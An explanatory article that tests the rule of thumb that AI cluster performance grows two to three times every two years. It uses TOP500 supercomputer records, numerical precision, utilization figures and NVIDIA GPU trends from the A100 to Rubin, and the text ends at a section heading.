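# Do AI Clusters Double in Performance Every Two Years? The Projection from Supercomputer and GPU Trends

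## What cluster performance means and how its growth is stated

An AI cluster is a large collection of specialized chips at one site, connected by a fast network so they can work together on a single job. The best-known job is training, which adjusts the billions of numbers inside an AI model to improve its outputs. One chip would take far too long to train the largest models, so companies split the work across thousands of chips, and lately hundreds of thousands. Predicting what AI developers will be able to train in 2028 or 2030 therefore requires some idea of how fast cluster performance is growing.

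A common rule of thumb, the two-year rule, is that AI cluster performance grows by a factor of two to three every two years, because supercomputers and GPUs (the graphics processors that do most AI work) have grown at about that pace. A rival view is that AI clusters follow a much faster trend of their own. A third is that clusters have followed this faster trend, but their growth will slow to the pace at which the chips themselves improve. All three are claims about "performance", which can refer to quite different numbers.

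### What counts as a cluster

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI supercomputer, or AI cluster, as a system that sits on one contiguous campus, contains chips suited to AI work, and reaches at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system at the time. The campus boundary is a compromise, because a single-building rule would split some systems, and a rule based on what a system can actually do would require network details that owners almost never publish. The leading system in the paper's dataset as of March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips, needed about 300 megawatts of power and contained roughly $7 billion of hardware.

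Chips on one campus do not always form a working AI cluster. *GPU Clusters*, a dataset from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, includes some machines built without the networking that the most demanding AI work needs. Epoch AI also warns that the owner of the largest data center may not use it as one training cluster, and that a cluster can span several campuses, though this is still uncommon. The growth rate of the largest site is therefore only a proxy for the growth rate of the largest training job.

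### FLOP/s and precision

Computing speed is measured in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. One operation is an addition or multiplication of two numbers, each stored as digits plus an exponent, as in scientific notation. AI training consists overwhelmingly of these operations, carried out in very large matrix multiplications. A teraFLOP/s is 10¹² operations per second and an exaFLOP/s is 10¹⁸.

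Precision is the number of bits the chip spends on each number. Pilz and colleagues compare it to the choice between writing 15,228,349,053.84 dollars and writing 15 billion dollars. The short version loses detail, but it takes up less memory and a chip can process it faster. NVIDIA's data sheet for the H100, the dominant AI chip of 2024, gives a sense of how much faster:

| Number format | Bits per number | H100 peak speed (teraFLOP/s) |
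|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 64 | 67 |
| FP32 | 32 | 67 |
| FP16 | 16 | 989 |
| FP8 | 8 | 1,979 |

The data sheet lists FP16 and FP8 speeds at twice these values. The chip reaches those higher speeds, labeled "with sparsity", only when it can skip a large share of zeros in the data. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the guide to its data center estimates, halves them because most uses don't benefit from sparsity. Even after halving, an H100 does about 30 times as many operations per second in FP8 as in FP64, the format that supercomputer rankings use. So a cluster's FLOP/s figure means very little unless the precision is given.

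Training has moved down this table over time. Developers mostly used FP32 until the 2010s and FP16 from the late 2010s, and as best Epoch AI can tell, most frontier training runs now use FP8. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 550-billion-parameter model pretrained mostly in a 4-bit format, with some layers kept in higher precision. When NVIDIA's researchers switched copies of the model back to 16 bits partway through, the average gap in training error stayed below 0.4%. On an H100, moving from FP32 to FP16 multiplies the headline speed by about 15, and moving from FP16 to FP8 doubles it again. That is a real gain if training still works, but with 4 bits already in use, few halvings of precision are left.

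Measures of the trend treat number precision differently. Pilz and colleagues fix it at FP16 and accept that this misses part of what companies gained from lower-precision formats. Using each chip's fastest format instead overstates the performance of clusters from the early 2020s that could run FP8 before many developers trained in it. Total Processing Performance multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the format, so an H100 gets the same score in FP8 as in FP16. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* puts that score at about 15,800.

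The most common unit for today's clusters is the H100-equivalent, which is a cluster's peak performance divided by that of one H100 at a stated precision. Epoch AI uses FP8 and divides by 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so a cluster with an FP8 peak of 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s counts as about a million H100s, whichever chips it holds. Epoch AI cautions that the unit is not well defined and gives more of a "sense" than a precise measurement. The unit works fairly well for machines built since about 2021. For older machines that lack FP8, the calculation divides an FP16 or FP32 speed by an FP8 speed, which is not really a like-for-like comparison.

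### Peak and sustained performance

Every figure so far is peak performance, which is the speed each chip's specification allows, added up over all the chips. It leaves out time spent waiting for memory or the network, or lost to breakdowns. Sustained performance is the speed a machine reaches on a real job.

LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer that ranked first in both the June and November 2026 TOP500 lists (TOP500, 2026), shows how much performance figures for one machine can differ. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives it a peak of 2.736 exaFLOP/s in FP64. It reached 2.198 exaFLOP/s, or 80% of peak, on Linpack, the benchmark used for the ranking, which times the solution of a huge system of linear equations. On HPCG, a benchmark with data-heavy patterns closer to those of real applications, it reached 0.022 exaFLOP/s, less than 1% of peak. On a variant of Linpack that allows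 lower precision, it reached 7.92 exaFLOP/s. All four figures are valid, but the largest is 360 times the smallest.

For AI training, the usual measure of the gap is model FLOPs utilization. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI infrastructure, defines it as the arithmetic the model itself performs per second, divided by the combined peak of all the chips. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pretraining run on 6,144 NVIDIA GB300 chips, with a combined FP16 peak of about 13.8 exaFLOP/s. The run used 21% of that peak in steady operation, or roughly 2.9 exaFLOP/s, and averaged 18% when the slow warm-up after each restart was included. There were 103 recoveries in 21.9 days, and only 77% of the elapsed time went to training steps that the company kept. Multiplying 18% by 77% suggests that the run turned about 14% of the cluster's peak into finished training.

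Other runs do much better. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of how to filter training data, reports an average of 558 teraFLOP/s per H100, which is 56% of the FP16 peak. Part of the difference is probably due to the design of Reflection AI's model, which activates only 23 billion of its 501 billion parameters for any one piece of text. This saves arithmetic but still leaves the chips with a lot of data to exchange. Pilz and colleagues assume 40% when they calculate what the largest training runs needed. Software changes can also speed up training without changing the peak. Reflection AI cut the time per training step by 10% by replacing one small routine that had been crowding out communication between chips.

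Growth rates based on peak figures are distorted only if the ratio of sustained to peak performance changes over time. If a cluster's peak doubled while its utilization fell from 40% to 20%, it would train models no faster than before. Growth figures for AI clusters are nearly always peak figures, because outsiders can often work out how many chips a company has but rarely learn how well it uses them. The supercomputer record, by contrast, consists mainly of sustained Linpack results. Peak FLOP/s is an even weaker guide to performance when running finished models than when training them. Pilz and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's H20 chip has about a seventh of the H100's peak FLOP/s but performs comparably on some of that work because of its fast memory.

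### The identity behind the forecasts

Peak performance is a product:

cluster performance = number of chips × performance per chip

This is how Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) calculates it. Two variants replace the chip count with something else that a builder has to pay for or find:

cluster performance = spending × performance per dollar

cluster performance = power × performance per watt

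For Colossus in March 2025, each version comes to about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s in FP16:

| What the builder supplied | What each unit delivered |
|---|---|
| 200,000 chips | 989 teraFLOP/s per chip |
| $7 billion of hardware | 0.028 teraFLOP/s per dollar |
| 300 megawatts | 0.66 teraFLOP/s per watt |

Multiplying cost by performance per dollar gives the same total as multiplying power by performance per watt, because both ratios come from dividing that total by the cost or the power. When two quantities multiply, so do their growth factors. If a builder has 1.5 times as many chips each year and each chip is 1.4 times as fast, the cluster's performance grows by a factor of 2.1 a year. With the same number of chips, it would grow by a factor of 1.4, which is the hardware pace, meaning the growth that comes from better chips alone.

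The hardware pace depends on what stays fixed. Suppose a new chip is twice as fast as the old one but costs 50% more and draws 50% more power. If the number of chips is fixed, the cluster doubles in speed. If the budget or the power supply is fixed, it gains only a third. A forecast that clusters will grow at the hardware pace is therefore incomplete without an assumption about whether chips, money or power will stop growing.

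Chip counts can be ambiguous because NVIDIA's GB200 "superchip" contains two B200 GPUs. The rack-sized GB200 NVL72 server contains 72 GPUs but 36 superchips. Epoch AI has found that industry sources who mention 50,000 "GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 GPUs. Confusing the two units makes a performance estimate wrong by a factor of two.

Many owners keep their chip counts secret, so analysts often estimate the counts from a site's power. Epoch AI estimates that power from permits, company statements or satellite pictures of the site's cooling equipment, then divides it by the power each chip needs, including that chip's share of the surrounding equipment. With a hypothetical 1,000-watt chip and the combined overhead factor of 1.74 that Epoch AI uses for some servers, 100 megawatts of computing equipment would imply about 57,000 chips. For the record-holding sites, Epoch AI expects its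 capacity estimates to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value about 80% of the time.

### Growth factors and doubling times

If performance grows by a constant factor g every year, it grows by gⁿ over n years, and its doubling time in years is

T = ln 2 / ln g

The yearly growth factor is the square root of the two-year factor. Performance that triples in two years grows by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, each year. Its doubling time is ln 2 / ln 1.73, or about 1.26 years (15 months).

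| Stated growth | Per year | Over two years | Over four years | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x in two years | 1.41x | 2x | 4x | 24 months |
| 3x in two years | 1.73x | 3x | 9x | 15 months |
| 2.5x a year | 2.5x | 6.25x | 39x | 9 months |
| 3.3x a year | 3.3x | about 11x | about 119x | 7 months |

The top two rows give the limits of the two-year rule. The bottom two give the rates that Pilz and colleagues measured for leading AI clusters and that Epoch AI measured for the largest AI data centers.

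"Doubles every two years" is the low end of "grows two to three times every two years", though some people use the two interchangeably. Doubling every two years multiplies performance by 4 after four years and by 32 after ten, while tripling multiplies it by 9 and 243.

A growth figure of 2.5x is also easy to misread if the time period is left out. Growth of 2.5x every two years fits the two-year rule, but 2.5x every year is far above it. After four years, the first gives 6.25x and the second 39x. Specialists also make conversion errors. A footnote in Pilz and colleagues gives yearly growth of 2.35x for a doubling time of 1.87 years, next to a calculation that correctly gives 1.45x. This kind of error is easy to catch, because anything that takes more than a year to double must grow by less than 2x a year.

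## The supercomputer record behind the two-year doubling

The supercomputer half of the two-year rule is based on the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers published every June and November. It is the longest and most consistent record of large machines. The speed of the No. 1 machine doubled about every two years between November 2018 and November 2026, which matches the lower end of the rule. But the pace has varied widely, from a doubling roughly every year until 2013 to four years for the latest doubling.

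### How the list works

In the 1980s Hans Meuer, a computer scientist at the University of Mannheim, counted the world's supercomputers each year and presented the totals at a small conference. By the end of the decade, new kinds of parallel machines had come onto the market, people no longer agreed on what a supercomputer was, and the totals no longer meant much. Meuer and his colleague Erich Strohmaier then dropped the fixed definition and decided to list the 500 fastest machines at any given time.

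Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues (2015), in *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing*, explain that they wanted measured speeds because vendors' estimates were often wild and sometimes described machines that did not work reliably or did not exist. They chose the Linpack benchmark mainly because more machines had published results for it than for any other. The main alternative was closer to real scientific programs, but it had results for at most 40% of the systems.

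The owner of a machine runs Linpack and submits the result. The speed is the number of operations, which a fixed formula gives for the size of the problem, divided by the running time. The rules don't allow changes to the algorithm that reduce the number of operations, so growth in the record comes from hardware and from tuning the software to it.

Submission to the list is voluntary. Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Green HPC* that almost nobody checks the results independently and that some owners of very fast machines, particularly large cloud companies, do not submit them.

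The list provides several measures of growth, which don't always agree. The speed of the No. 1 machine depends on a few very large purchases, mostly by governments. Another measure is the combined speed of all 500 machines. The speed of the machine in 500th place, the minimum needed to make the list, reflects growth among ordinary supercomputers.

Linpack overstates the speed most scientific programs achieve, but this seems to have had little effect on the growth rate, at least in the list's first two decades. Strohmaier and colleagues compared the No. 1 machines with the winners of the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for performance on real scientific applications. The winning programs averaged about half the Linpack speed of that year's No. 1 machine, and their speed grew 1.85x a year, compared with 1.89x for the No. 1 machines.

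### The fast climb and the break

The first TOP500 leader, in June 1993, was a 1,024-processor machine at Los Alamos National Laboratory. TOP500's *No 1. system in June 1993* gives its speed as 59.7 gigaflop/s (billion operations per second), less than a thousandth of what a single H100 can do in FP64. Twenty years later the leader was China's Tianhe-2, with 33.86 petaflop/s (quadrillion operations per second) according to R&D World. The top speed had grown about 567,000-fold, or 19 doublings in 20 years.

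The combined speed of the list grew almost as fast. ScienceBlog reported that the 500th machine of June 2005, at 1.166 teraflop/s, was about as powerful as the entire list of June 1993. By November 2013 the combined speed had reached 250 petaflop/s, according to The Register (2014), which is one doubling every 14 months since June 1993.

Growth then slowed, first among the smaller machines. Strohmaier and colleagues fitted exponential curves to the list and found that the first machine, the last machine and the average all grew 1.91x a year until 2008. After that, the last machine grew only 1.55x a year, while the average held up until about 2013. Benhari and colleagues, who looked at the No. 1 machine and the average, also see a clear break in the second half of 2013. A few very large purchases kept the slowdown from showing in the average for those five years.

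These are the doubling times before and after the break:

| | 1993 to 2013 | 2013 to 2026 | Whole record |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 1 machine | 1.05 years | 2.2 years | 1.3 years |
| All 500 combined | 1.15 years | 2.1 years | 1.4 years |

Writers often compare this record with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a regular pace, but the result depends on which pace they use. Strohmaier and colleagues use a doubling every 18 months (1.59x a year), and by that standard recent growth is slow. Benhari and colleagues use a doubling every two years, and find that performance on the list has grown slightly faster than that.

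### Why growth slowed

Strohmaier and colleagues separated the number of processor chips in newly listed machines from the speed of each chip, leaving out machines with GPUs or other special processors. Chip speed grew 1.45x a year both before and after 2008. The number of chips per machine grew 1.29x a year before 2008 but only 1.07x a year afterward. Multiplied together, these rates give total growth of about 1.9x a year before 2008 and 1.55x afterward, almost exactly the growth seen on the list. Performance growth slowed because builders were adding chips less quickly.

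One likely reason is power. For decades chip makers had benefited from Dennard scaling, which Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM described in 1974. As transistors shrink, they need less voltage and can switch faster, while the power used per square millimeter of chip stays the same. A transistor's power use is proportional to its capacitance (the charge it must move per volt) times the square of the voltage times the switching speed. If every dimension shrinks to 0.7 times its size, capacitance and voltage fall by the same factor and switching speed rises by 1.4x, so each transistor uses about half as much power. Twice as many fit in the same area, so the chip can do about 2.8 times as much work for the same electricity.

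This stopped in the mid-2000s. At very low voltages, transistors leak current even when switched off, so designers could no longer keep lowering the voltage. If voltage and switching speed stay constant, the same shrink cuts each transistor's power only to 0.7 times its previous level, so a chip with twice as many transistors does twice the work but uses 1.4 times the power. Designers responded by putting more processor cores on each chip instead of making each core faster.

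The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* links the slowdown from 2008 to the end of Dennard scaling. Individual chips still improved at the old rate, possibly because the extra cores kept making them faster. But those cores may also have made chips use more power, which would have made it harder to keep adding chips. The timing fits this explanation, but Strohmaier and colleagues did not test it.

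In *TOP500 Meanderings*, Feldman (2017) reports that the largest power draw on the list rose from about 2 megawatts in 2007 to 17.8 megawatts in 2017. Once a machine needs more power than its building can supply, the owner has to put up a new building, wait for more efficient chips or rent capacity elsewhere. Feldman also notes that the average machine was staying on the list three times as long as in 2008, which suggests that owners were replacing machines less often. He suspects that Moore's law was slowing as well, which would mean fewer extra transistors with each new generation of chips.

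Some buyers chose machines that drew less power, so the top speed grew slowly between 2013 and 2018 even though hardware was still improving quickly. Tianhe-2, which led the list in 2013, drew 17.8 megawatts. Summit, which led it in November 2018, was 4.2 times as fast but drew only 9.8 megawatts, so it did nearly eight times as much work per watt. If its owner, the US Department of Energy, had built it to draw as much power as Tianhe-2, Summit would have reached about 260 petaflop/s instead of 143.5, and the top speed would have doubled every 1.8 years instead of every 2.6.

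Budgets didn't grow much either. The Department of Energy's next top-ranked machines, Frontier and El Capitan, cost about $600 million each. Frontier took first place in June 2022 and El Capitan in November 2024. El Capitan's first score was 1.6 times Frontier's first score, with about 40% more power. This is a fair example of how fast hardware improves on a fixed budget, and it implies a doubling time of between three and a half and four years.

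### The top machine since 2018

The most direct test of the two-year rule is to compare the No. 1 machines from every second November. The last column shows each machine's Linpack speed divided by its power draw.

| November | No. 1 machine | Speed (petaflop/s) | Growth in two years | Power (megawatts) | Gigaflop/s per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Summit | 143.5 | | 9.8 | 14.7 |
| 2020 | Fugaku | 442 | 3.1x | 29.9 | 14.8 |
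| 2022 | Frontier | 1,102 | 2.5x | 21.1 | 52.2 |
| 2024 | El Capitan | 1,742 | 1.6x | 29.6 | 58.9 |
| 2026 | LineShine | 2,198 | 1.3x | 42.2 | 52.1 |

From Summit to LineShine, the top speed grew 15.3-fold, doubling every 2.0 years on average. Most of that growth came between 2018 and 2022, when the top speed grew 7.7-fold, or one doubling every 1.4 years. It only doubled between 2022 and 2026. "Two to three times every two years" fits the first half well, with one step slightly above the range, but is wrong for the second.

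The sources of growth changed too. TOP500's *November 2018* (2018) lists Summit's power draw as 9.8 megawatts, and TOP500's *Highlights* (2020) lists Fugaku's as 29.9. Fugaku was three times as fast as Summit but drew three times the power, with almost no gain in work per watt. Frontier gained speed through efficiency instead. According to TOP500's *Highlights* (2022), it used 21.1 megawatts, 30% less than Fugaku, and did 3.5 times as much work per watt.

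Since then, the fastest supercomputers have hardly become more efficient. LineShine is twice as fast as Frontier was in 2022 and uses twice as much power. This is partly because LineShine, as TOP500 notes, uses only CPUs, general-purpose processors that usually do less arithmetic per watt than GPUs. But even El Capitan, which has accelerators, is only about a tenth more efficient than Frontier.

Fugaku and El Capitan each used about 30 megawatts, and Frontier used 25 after later upgrades, but LineShine used more than four times as much power as Summit. Without that increase, the top speed would have grown only 3.5-fold in eight years, doubling about every 4.4 years.

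The last step, from El Capitan to LineShine, is weaker than it looks because owners can rerun Linpack after a machine enters the list and raise its score with better tuning or a few extra processors. El Capitan's score rose to 1.809 exaflop/s in TOP500's *November 2025* (2025), which reduces LineShine's lead to 1.2x. Frontier's score rose from 1.102 to 1.353 exaflop/s between 2022 and 2024 with only 4% more cores. That 23% gain is nearly as large as the whole step from El Capitan to LineShine.

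Peak speed, the figure normally quoted for AI clusters, did not grow at the top of the list over those two years. TOP500's *Highlights* (2024) gives El Capitan a peak of 2.746 exaflop/s, slightly more than LineShine's 2.736. LineShine ranked higher because it reached 80% of its peak on Linpack, while El Capitan reached 63%.

The two-year growth factors also depend on which years are compared. In November of each odd-numbered year from 2017 to 2025, the leading systems were TaihuLight at 93 petaflop/s, Summit at 148.6, Fugaku at 442, Frontier at 1,194 and El Capitan at 1,809. The growth factors are 1.6x, 3.0x, 2.7x and 1.5x, and the doubling time over the eight years is 1.9 years. The average doubling time barely changes, but the two-year periods in which performance at least doubled are now those from 2019 to 2023. Because there are so few new leaders, each factor depends as much on when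 one machine was bought as on the trend.

### The rest of the list

The combined speed of all 500 machines gives a smoother record. It was 1.41 exaflop/s in November 2018, according to TOP500 (2018), and 19.57 exaflop/s in November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026).

| November | All 500 combined (exaflop/s) | Growth in two years | 500th machine (petaflop/s) | Growth in two years |
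|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1.41 | | 0.87 | |
| 2020 | 2.43 | 1.7x | 1.32 | 1.5x |
| 2022 | 4.86 | 2.0x | 1.73 | 1.3x |
| 2024 | 11.72 | 2.4x | 2.31 | 1.3x |
| 2026 | 19.57 | 1.7x | 2.86 | 1.2x |

The list's total performance grew 13.9-fold in eight years, or one doubling every 2.1 years. This is close to the rate for the No. 1 machine, but the two grew at different times. When Fugaku tripled the top speed in 2020, TOP500 (2020) described "a flattening performance growth curve", because the other machines had added little. The total then grew fastest between 2022 and 2024, when growth in the top speed had already slowed. More than half of that increase came from four machines that were not in the top ten in 2022: El Capitan, Aurora, Microsoft's Eagle and the Italian energy company Eni's HPC6. The list had one machine above an exaflop/s on Linpack in 2022, three in 2024 and five in 2026.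 The total kept rising because more sites bought machines of about the same size, so its growth is weak evidence of how fast the largest single machine can grow.

The two-year rule does not hold for the 500th machine in any period. Its speed doubled only about every 4.7 years. Growth in the list's total speed may now be slowing as well. The total rose only 4.4% between June and November 2026, when the list had a record-low number of new machines. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that TOP500 blames the lack of new machines on AI companies buying scarce parts.

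Gains in work per watt have slowed similarly. Benhari and colleagues found that the highest efficiency on the list rose from 4.5 gigaflop/s per watt in late 2013 to 65.4 in 2023, doubling every 2.6 years. The best figure was 72.7 in November 2024, and TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) gives 73.3 for June 2026, a gain of less than 1% in a year and a half.

Part of this may reflect chip makers' focus on the low-precision arithmetic that AI uses. A machine that SoftBank built with NVIDIA's B200 chips ran 24.4 times as fast on the lower-precision variant of Linpack as on the standard one, compared with about 8 times for machines with the older A100 and H100 chips. If newer chips gain mostly in low-precision arithmetic, a ranking based on FP64 performance will miss much of their progress.

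### What the 1.87-year doubling time refers to

Benhari and colleagues report an average doubling time of 1.87 years for Linpack speed, slightly shorter than the two years of Moore's law. Pilz and colleagues cite this number for the No. 1 machine, in the footnote that contains the conversion error described above. It fits the two-year rule well, since it means growth of 2.1x every two years.

A doubling time of 1.87 years can't be right for the No. 1 machine since 1993. TOP500's *Highlights* (2023) lists Frontier at 1.194 exaflop/s in November 2023, 20 million times the speed of the first leader in June 1993. That is 24.3 doublings in 30.4 years, or one every 1.25 years. At one doubling every 1.87 years, the fastest supercomputer of November 2023 would have reached only 4.7 petaflop/s, about 1/250 of Frontier's speed. The 1.87-year figure also doesn't fit the whole history of the list's combined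 performance, which doubled about every 1.3 years between 1993 and 2022.

Benhari and colleagues don't state which machines or years the average covers. It appears beside a graph that shows both the No. 1 machine and the average of all 500. Another table in their paper lists growth over three four-year periods between November 2010 and November 2022. The No. 1 machine grew 13.2x, 4.24x and 7.68x, or about 430x in total, which is a doubling every 1.4 years. All 500 machines together grew 7.07x, 4.58x and 3.44x, or about 111x in total, which is a doubling every 1.8 years. The 1.87 figure is therefore close to the doubling time of the whole list since about 2010.

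The 1.87-year figure is also close to the doubling time of the No. 1 machine's performance after the break, which was about 1.95 years between November 2013 and November 2023. Reading it as a post-break figure is less natural, because Benhari and colleagues present 1.87 years as the overall average and then add that, after the break, doubling came very close to Moore's two years.

The method of averaging could also explain a high doubling time. The top speed doubled every 2.0 years from Summit to LineShine, but averaging the doubling times of the four steps between them gives 2.9 years, because a slow step has a very long doubling time and pulls the average up. It is unclear whether Benhari and colleagues did anything like this, but if they did, 1.87 years would be a poor figure to project from.

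The 1.87-year doubling time is safest to use as a rough rate for the whole list since about 2010. It gives 2.1x growth every two years, while a doubling time of 1.25 years gives 3.0x, so the two figures fall almost exactly at the ends of "two to three times". However, 19 of the 24 doublings behind the 3.0x figure happened before June 2013.

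## The case that AI clusters grow two to three times every two years

Besides the supercomputer record, the two-year rule relies on the steady improvement of GPUs. No publication seems to set out the whole argument for AI clusters, so the following version is a reconstruction:

1. The fastest supercomputers double in speed about every two years.
2. GPUs improve at a similar pace or slightly faster.
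3. AI clusters consist of the same chips, networks and cooling equipment as supercomputers.
4. AI clusters should therefore become two to three times as fast every two years.

This argument has the advantage of relying on public records of chip and supercomputer speeds, which go back decades, whereas companies' budgets and building plans are often secret and change quickly. The chip and supercomputer records also give about the same growth rate, and the range of two to three times is wide enough to allow for a moderate error in either.

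The first step uses the speed of the No. 1 supercomputer, which doubled every 2.0 years on average between 2018 and 2026. The second step is less certain because estimates of GPU progress range from 1.4x to more than 5x every two years.

### How fast GPUs improve

Epoch AI finds that the FP16 speed of machine-learning chips has grown 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years. Its earlier study, *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), found the same doubling time for FP32 across 47 GPUs and other AI chips commonly used in machine-learning experiments since 2010.

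Progress looks faster in a study that covers only NVIDIA's data-center GPUs. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) collected the specifications of 102 GPUs, from the C870 of 2007 to the B300 of 2025. They fitted an exponential curve, Y = αe^(βt), to the speeds, where t is the year, so the yearly growth rate is e^β − 1.

The table converts both sets of results into growth over two years. The two FP64 rows differ because NVIDIA gives some of its data-center GPUs far fewer FP64 circuits than others.

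| Chips and number format | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips from many makers, FP16 | 36% | 2.3 years | 1.85x |
| NVIDIA data-center GPUs, FP16 | 62% | 1.43 years | 2.6x |
| NVIDIA data-center GPUs, FP32 | 51% | 1.67 years | 2.3x |
| The same, FP64, many FP64 circuits | 40% | 2.05 years | 2.0x |
| The same, FP64, few FP64 circuits | 20% | 3.79 years | 1.4x |

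The choice of chips explains part of the gap between 1.85x and 2.6x. Epoch AI's list includes consumer graphics cards and many specialized chips. One of its 2023 entries is NVIDIA's RTX 4070, a gaming card that does 29 teraFLOP/s in FP16, compared with 989 for the H100 from the year before. If a trend line weights every model equally, a card that no large cluster uses affects it as much as the chip that dominates the market.

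The other reason is how the two studies treat tensor cores, circuits for multiplying small matrices that NVIDIA has built into its data-center GPUs since 2017. The first version could multiply two 4×4 matrices and add a third every clock cycle, which takes 64 multiplications and 64 additions. Epoch AI tracks the speeds of tensor cores and ordinary cores separately. On ordinary cores, the H100 is only about 1.7 times as fast as its predecessor, the A100, but on tensor cores it is 3.2 times as fast. The separation isn't complete, since Epoch AI lists the newer B200 at 2,200 teraFLOP/s in both series.

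Del Sozzo and colleagues use whichever kind of core is faster, arguing that the two kinds compete for space on the chip, so a designer can trade some of one for more of the other. This seems the better choice for forecasting AI clusters, because training relies on tensor cores.

However, it also makes their FP16 trend steeper than progress within a single kind of hardware. NVIDIA's GPUs had no FP16 circuits before 2016, so the study uses FP32 speeds for older chips. The trend therefore includes gains from both the switch to 16 bits and the arrival of tensor cores. On the V100 of 2017, those two changes together raised speed about 8x, from 16 teraFLOP/s in FP32 on ordinary cores to 120 in FP16 on tensor cores.

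An eightfold gain is three doublings. The fitted trend implies about 12.6 doublings between 2007 and 2025. Without those three, performance would have doubled every 1.9 years, or grown 2.1x every two years. This rough calculation suggests that the underlying pace is closer to the bottom of the two-to-threefold range than the fitted 2.6x.

An estimate that starts in 2020 avoids the problem. Prasanna (2026), in *When Does Distributed AI Inference Need More Wide-Area Bandwidth?*, calculates that 16-bit speed grew 48% a year, or 2.2x every two years, from the A100 of 2020 to the B200, which he dates to 2025. But Epoch AI lists the B200 under March 2024, and spreading the same gain over four years instead of five gives about 63% a year, or 2.7x every two years.

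Large AI clusters also use the best chips available, which improve a little faster than the average chip. When Del Sozzo and colleagues kept only the top GPU of each year, FP16 growth rose to 69% a year, or 2.8x in two years. Pilz and colleagues found that speed per chip in the leading AI clusters grew 1.6x a year, or about 2.6x in two years. They suggest this is faster than the general trend because those clusters mostly contain leading chips.

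The highest well-known figure is Huang's law, named after NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang. According to its 2024 version, GPU performance for AI grew 1,000-fold in eight years, or 5.6x every two years. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that this figure compares the P100 of 2016, at 19 teraFLOP/s in FP16, with a Blackwell chip at 20,000 teraFLOP/s in a 4-bit format with sparsity. Lower precision accounts for a factor of four and sparsity for another factor of two. In dense FP16 the gain is about 130-fold, or 3.4x every two years, and much of that came in a single step when tensor cores were introduced. Measured from the V100 of 2017, the gain is 2.4x every two years.

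### From the A100 to Rubin

The table covers the four generations of NVIDIA chips that have filled most large AI clusters since 2020, for comparison with the estimates above. All speeds are dense, meaning without sparsity.

| Chip | Date | FP16 (teraFLOP/s) | Gain | FP8 (teraFLOP/s) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | May 2020 | 312 | | no FP8 | |
| H100 | September 2022 | 989 | 3.2x | 1,979 | |
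| Blackwell (GB200, per GPU) | June 2024 | 2,500 | 2.5x | 5,000 | 2.5x |
| Rubin | August 2026 | 4,000 | 1.6x | 17,500 | 3.5x |

Epoch AI lists the first three dates. The Rubin date is the month NVIDIA first shipped racks for revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*.

NVIDIA's FP16 figures for its last two GPU generations are not directly comparable, because the Blackwell figure includes sparsity and the Rubin figure does not. NVIDIA lists 360 petaFLOP/s for a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs and 288 for a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs. Halving the Blackwell figure to remove the effect of sparsity gives 180 petaFLOP/s per rack, or 2.5 per GPU, which matches the dense figure from SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm.

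From the A100 to Rubin, FP16 speed grew 12.8-fold in six and a quarter years. That is 1.5x a year or 2.3x every two years, with a doubling time of 20 months. Growth over the whole period therefore fits the two-year rule well.

The gains shrink from one generation to the next, but some of this comes from the dates. The two-year rates are 2.7x, 3.0x and 1.5x. NVIDIA had only just brought the B200 into full production when Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin GPUs in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027* reported on the company's plans in early 2025. Dating Blackwell to March 2025 changes the last two rates to 2.1x and 1.9x. This slightly overstates Rubin's rate, because Rubin is dated by its first shipments and Blackwell by full production. But NVIDIA expected Rubin systems to bring in about a fifth of its data-center revenue within a quarter of those shipments, so the delay before volume sales was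 short.

For Rubin, the growth estimate depends more on numerical precision than on the dates chosen. FP8 was twice as fast as FP16 on the H100 and Blackwell, but it is 4.4 times as fast on Rubin. Between September 2022 and August 2026, speed per GPU therefore grew 4.0-fold in FP16 and 8.8-fold in FP8, or about 2x and 3x every two years, which happen to be the two ends of the rule's range.

This also weakens a simplification in Del Sozzo and colleagues' study. They leave out FP8 and 4-bit formats because speed usually doubles when the number of bits halves, so the FP16 trend can stand in for the others. They note one exception, the B300, which is about three times as fast in 4-bit arithmetic as in FP8. Rubin is a much larger exception, and a forecast based only on FP16 will miss more than half of its gain.

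The FP8 figure is probably the better guide for training large models, since most frontier runs now seem to use that format. NVIDIA projects that training a 10-trillion-parameter model in a month will take a quarter as many Rubin GPUs as Blackwell GPUs. That fourfold gain is far closer to the 3.5x in FP8 than to the 1.6x in FP16, but it is a vendor's projection for a workload NVIDIA chose. Rubin's memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data in and out of its memory, is only 2.4x Blackwell's, so jobs that spend much of their time waiting for data will gain less than the FP8 figure suggests.

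FP64 speed has instead fallen, from 67 teraFLOP/s on the H100 to 40 on Blackwell and 33 on Rubin. This complicates the argument, because the supercomputer record in the first step measures FP64, while the GPU trend in the second step is mainly about FP16. The two growth rates are similar, but the supercomputer rate can't simply result from the GPU rate.

### What counts as one GPU

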